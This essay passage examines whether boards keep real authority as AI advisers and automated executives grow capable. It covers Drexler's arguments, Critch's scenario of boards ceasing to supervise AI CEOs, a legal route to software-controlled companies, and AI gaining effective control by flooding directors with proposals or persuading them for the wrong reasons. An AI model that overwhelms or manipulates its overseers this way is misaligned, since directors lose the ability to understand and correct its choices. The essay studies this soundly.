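In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argued that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, even if the AI is superhuman. He expected people to let AI act directly on tactical decisions, such as those in missile defence or high-speed trading, where whoever waits for a person may lose. A strategy, by contrast, guides actions over months or years. Choosing it well matters more than choosing it quickly, the stakes are higher, and people may disagree about what counts as success.

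His central point was that a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people can have nearly all the benefit of its judgement and still make the choice themselves. The system can offer several plans, each better than the others in some respect, and let people weigh the benefits, drawbacks and risks. It doesn't need to rank every possible future on a single scale to do this.

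Drexler also argued that people can take their time choosing a plan that then allows fast reactions. American nuclear strategy took decades to develop, yet it provides for an immediate counterstrike. A board could similarly approve a plan that lets AI cut prices within minutes if a rival does. In an emergency, a person could choose quickly, by instinct, from a menu of good options. Drexler thought surprises too fast even for this would be rare.

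He concluded that senior people would keep their authority unless someone forced them out. This assumed that people lacked high confidence that AI would consistently make the choices they would want. If they had that confidence, they would have less reason to keep making the decisions themselves. The argument is therefore strongest while AI is capable but not fully trusted, which describes 2026 fairly well.

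### When rivals delegate

In Critch's story, unlike in Drexler's account, competition leads boards to stop supervising their automated chief executives. Andon Labs' founders also disagree with Drexler. They regard keeping humans in the loop as an illusion that will not hold at scale, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026).

How much a delay costs depends on how long the decision stays useful. Suppose an insurer's board takes two weeks to choose a plan that will bring in money steadily for a year. The wait costs about 4% of the plan's value, which is worthwhile if the directors' judgement makes plans at least 4% better on average, for instance by stopping one worthless plan in 25. If AI lets rivals respond ten times as fast, so that a plan is out of date after about five weeks, the same two-week wait costs 38% of the plan's value.

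Drexler could reply that the board should choose faster. If it picked from a menu within a day, the loss from the delay would be less than 3% even then. This answers the concern about speed well, but directors with a day to consider a plan will understand less of it than directors with two weeks. Competition could therefore leave the choice with the directors while steadily reducing how much they know about what they are choosing.

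His distinction between tactics and strategy is also hard to maintain in a working business. A single pastry order looks tactical and is too small to need a board's approval, but Mona's decisions about orders together turned a café that served food into one that served almost none, which is a change of strategy. People can therefore reserve every "strategic" decision for themselves and still have the strategy set by the many small decisions they delegate.

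Drexler allowed that senior people might lose their authority if more powerful people stopped trusting them. Investors who see an AI-led rival earning more could stop trusting a cautious board and take away its authority. This pressure depends on delegation being more profitable, as it is in high-speed trading. It has not been in Andon Labs' shops, so they do not yet test Drexler's argument.

### What the law requires of directors

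Company law often requires boards to include humans. Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be human. Britain requires at least one human director, and Germany requires the members of a public company's management board to be human. A board may still follow an AI's advice on everything. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert's report, but its statute describes the expert as a person, so it is unclear how far the protection covers advice from software.

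Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American limited liability companies offer a way around the need for a person. These companies have owners, called members, and do not need a board. Someone could set one up as its only member, sign an operating agreement that commits the company to whatever a program decides, and then withdraw. If the company survived without members, the software would control a legal person that could own property and sign contracts, even though the software itself had no legal standing.

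The difficult step is keeping the company in existence without members, because many state laws dissolve a memberless company after a set period, often 90 days. Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement could override this rule, or that two companies could own each other so that each always had a member. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept either arrangement. Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted that the method worked but warned in 2018 that it would appeal most to criminals, because there would be nobody to imprison.

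Some legislators have tried to rule this out. Utah passed a law in 2024 that denies legal personhood to AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would do the same and also bar AI from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Its ban on AI managers would go further than the usual rules about directors, because it might apply to a system like Luna, which runs one shop for a company with human directors.

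Governments have also given AI titles. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and promised that it would keep corruption out of government contracts. Diella had begun as an assistant on the state's website for public services. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister, and gave the software itself no legal responsibility. A few months later, a court placed the head and deputy head of the agency that had developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated allegations of rigged tenders. Whatever the outcome of that case, the people who build and maintain an AI official can influence it in ways that aren't apparent from its title.

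### Formal authority and real influence

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished two kinds of authority in a 1997 article. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. A manager with the right to decide may simply approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes. If the manager understands a matter independently with probability *E*, and the subordinate understands it with probability *e*, the subordinate has real authority in a share of cases equal to

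(1 − *E*) × *e*

provided that the manager prefers accepting an informed proposal to doing nothing.

Suppose an insurer's directors have time to examine 20 proposals a month properly, and an AI system always has an informed proposal ready. If it makes 40 proposals a month, the directors examine half of them and the AI has real authority over the other half. If it makes 400, its share is 95%, and at 4,000 it is 99.5%. The directors' legal powers don't change. They can protect themselves by examining the proposals with the most at stake, which is essentially Drexler's advice, but this works only if they can identify those proposals before examining them.

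Approval records are a poor guide to who is really in charge. Seymour Cash had to approve Claudius's financial decisions and granted about eight in nine of the requests for leniency. That could mean that Claudius made sensible requests or that Seymour did not check them carefully, and Anthropic's judgement of Seymour suggests the second. Conversely, Luna appeared to decide on the dismissal at Andon Market, but people had all of the formal authority and much of the real authority, because they chose when to raise the matter and what Luna should consider.

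An AI adviser can also gain influence by being persuasive. Drexler argued that developers could train AI to forecast the results of each option without training it to get any particular option accepted. He admitted that competition might still favour systems whose advice appeals to people for the wrong reasons, just as it favours news that spreads whether or not it is true. A company that buys the adviser its directors like best may not notice if they like its advice for the wrong reasons.

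Microsoft addressed part of the problem in September 2026, when it published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. If models followed the code reliably, it would protect people's power to stop an AI system, which Critch's boards eventually lose. But the people in charge would still have to notice when to use that power, and even an obedient model can flood a board with proposals.

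Directors who want real authority need more time for each decision or better help in understanding it. Drexler proposed giving them separate AI systems as critics, which would look for risks in a plan and explain its likely effects. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this raises *E*. If the critics let the insurer's directors examine 200 proposals a month instead of 20, the AI's share of real authority over 400 proposals would fall from 95% to 50%. The directors would then depend on the critics, which would have to be different enough from the planner to catch its mistakes. Seymour Cash was not different enough to do this.
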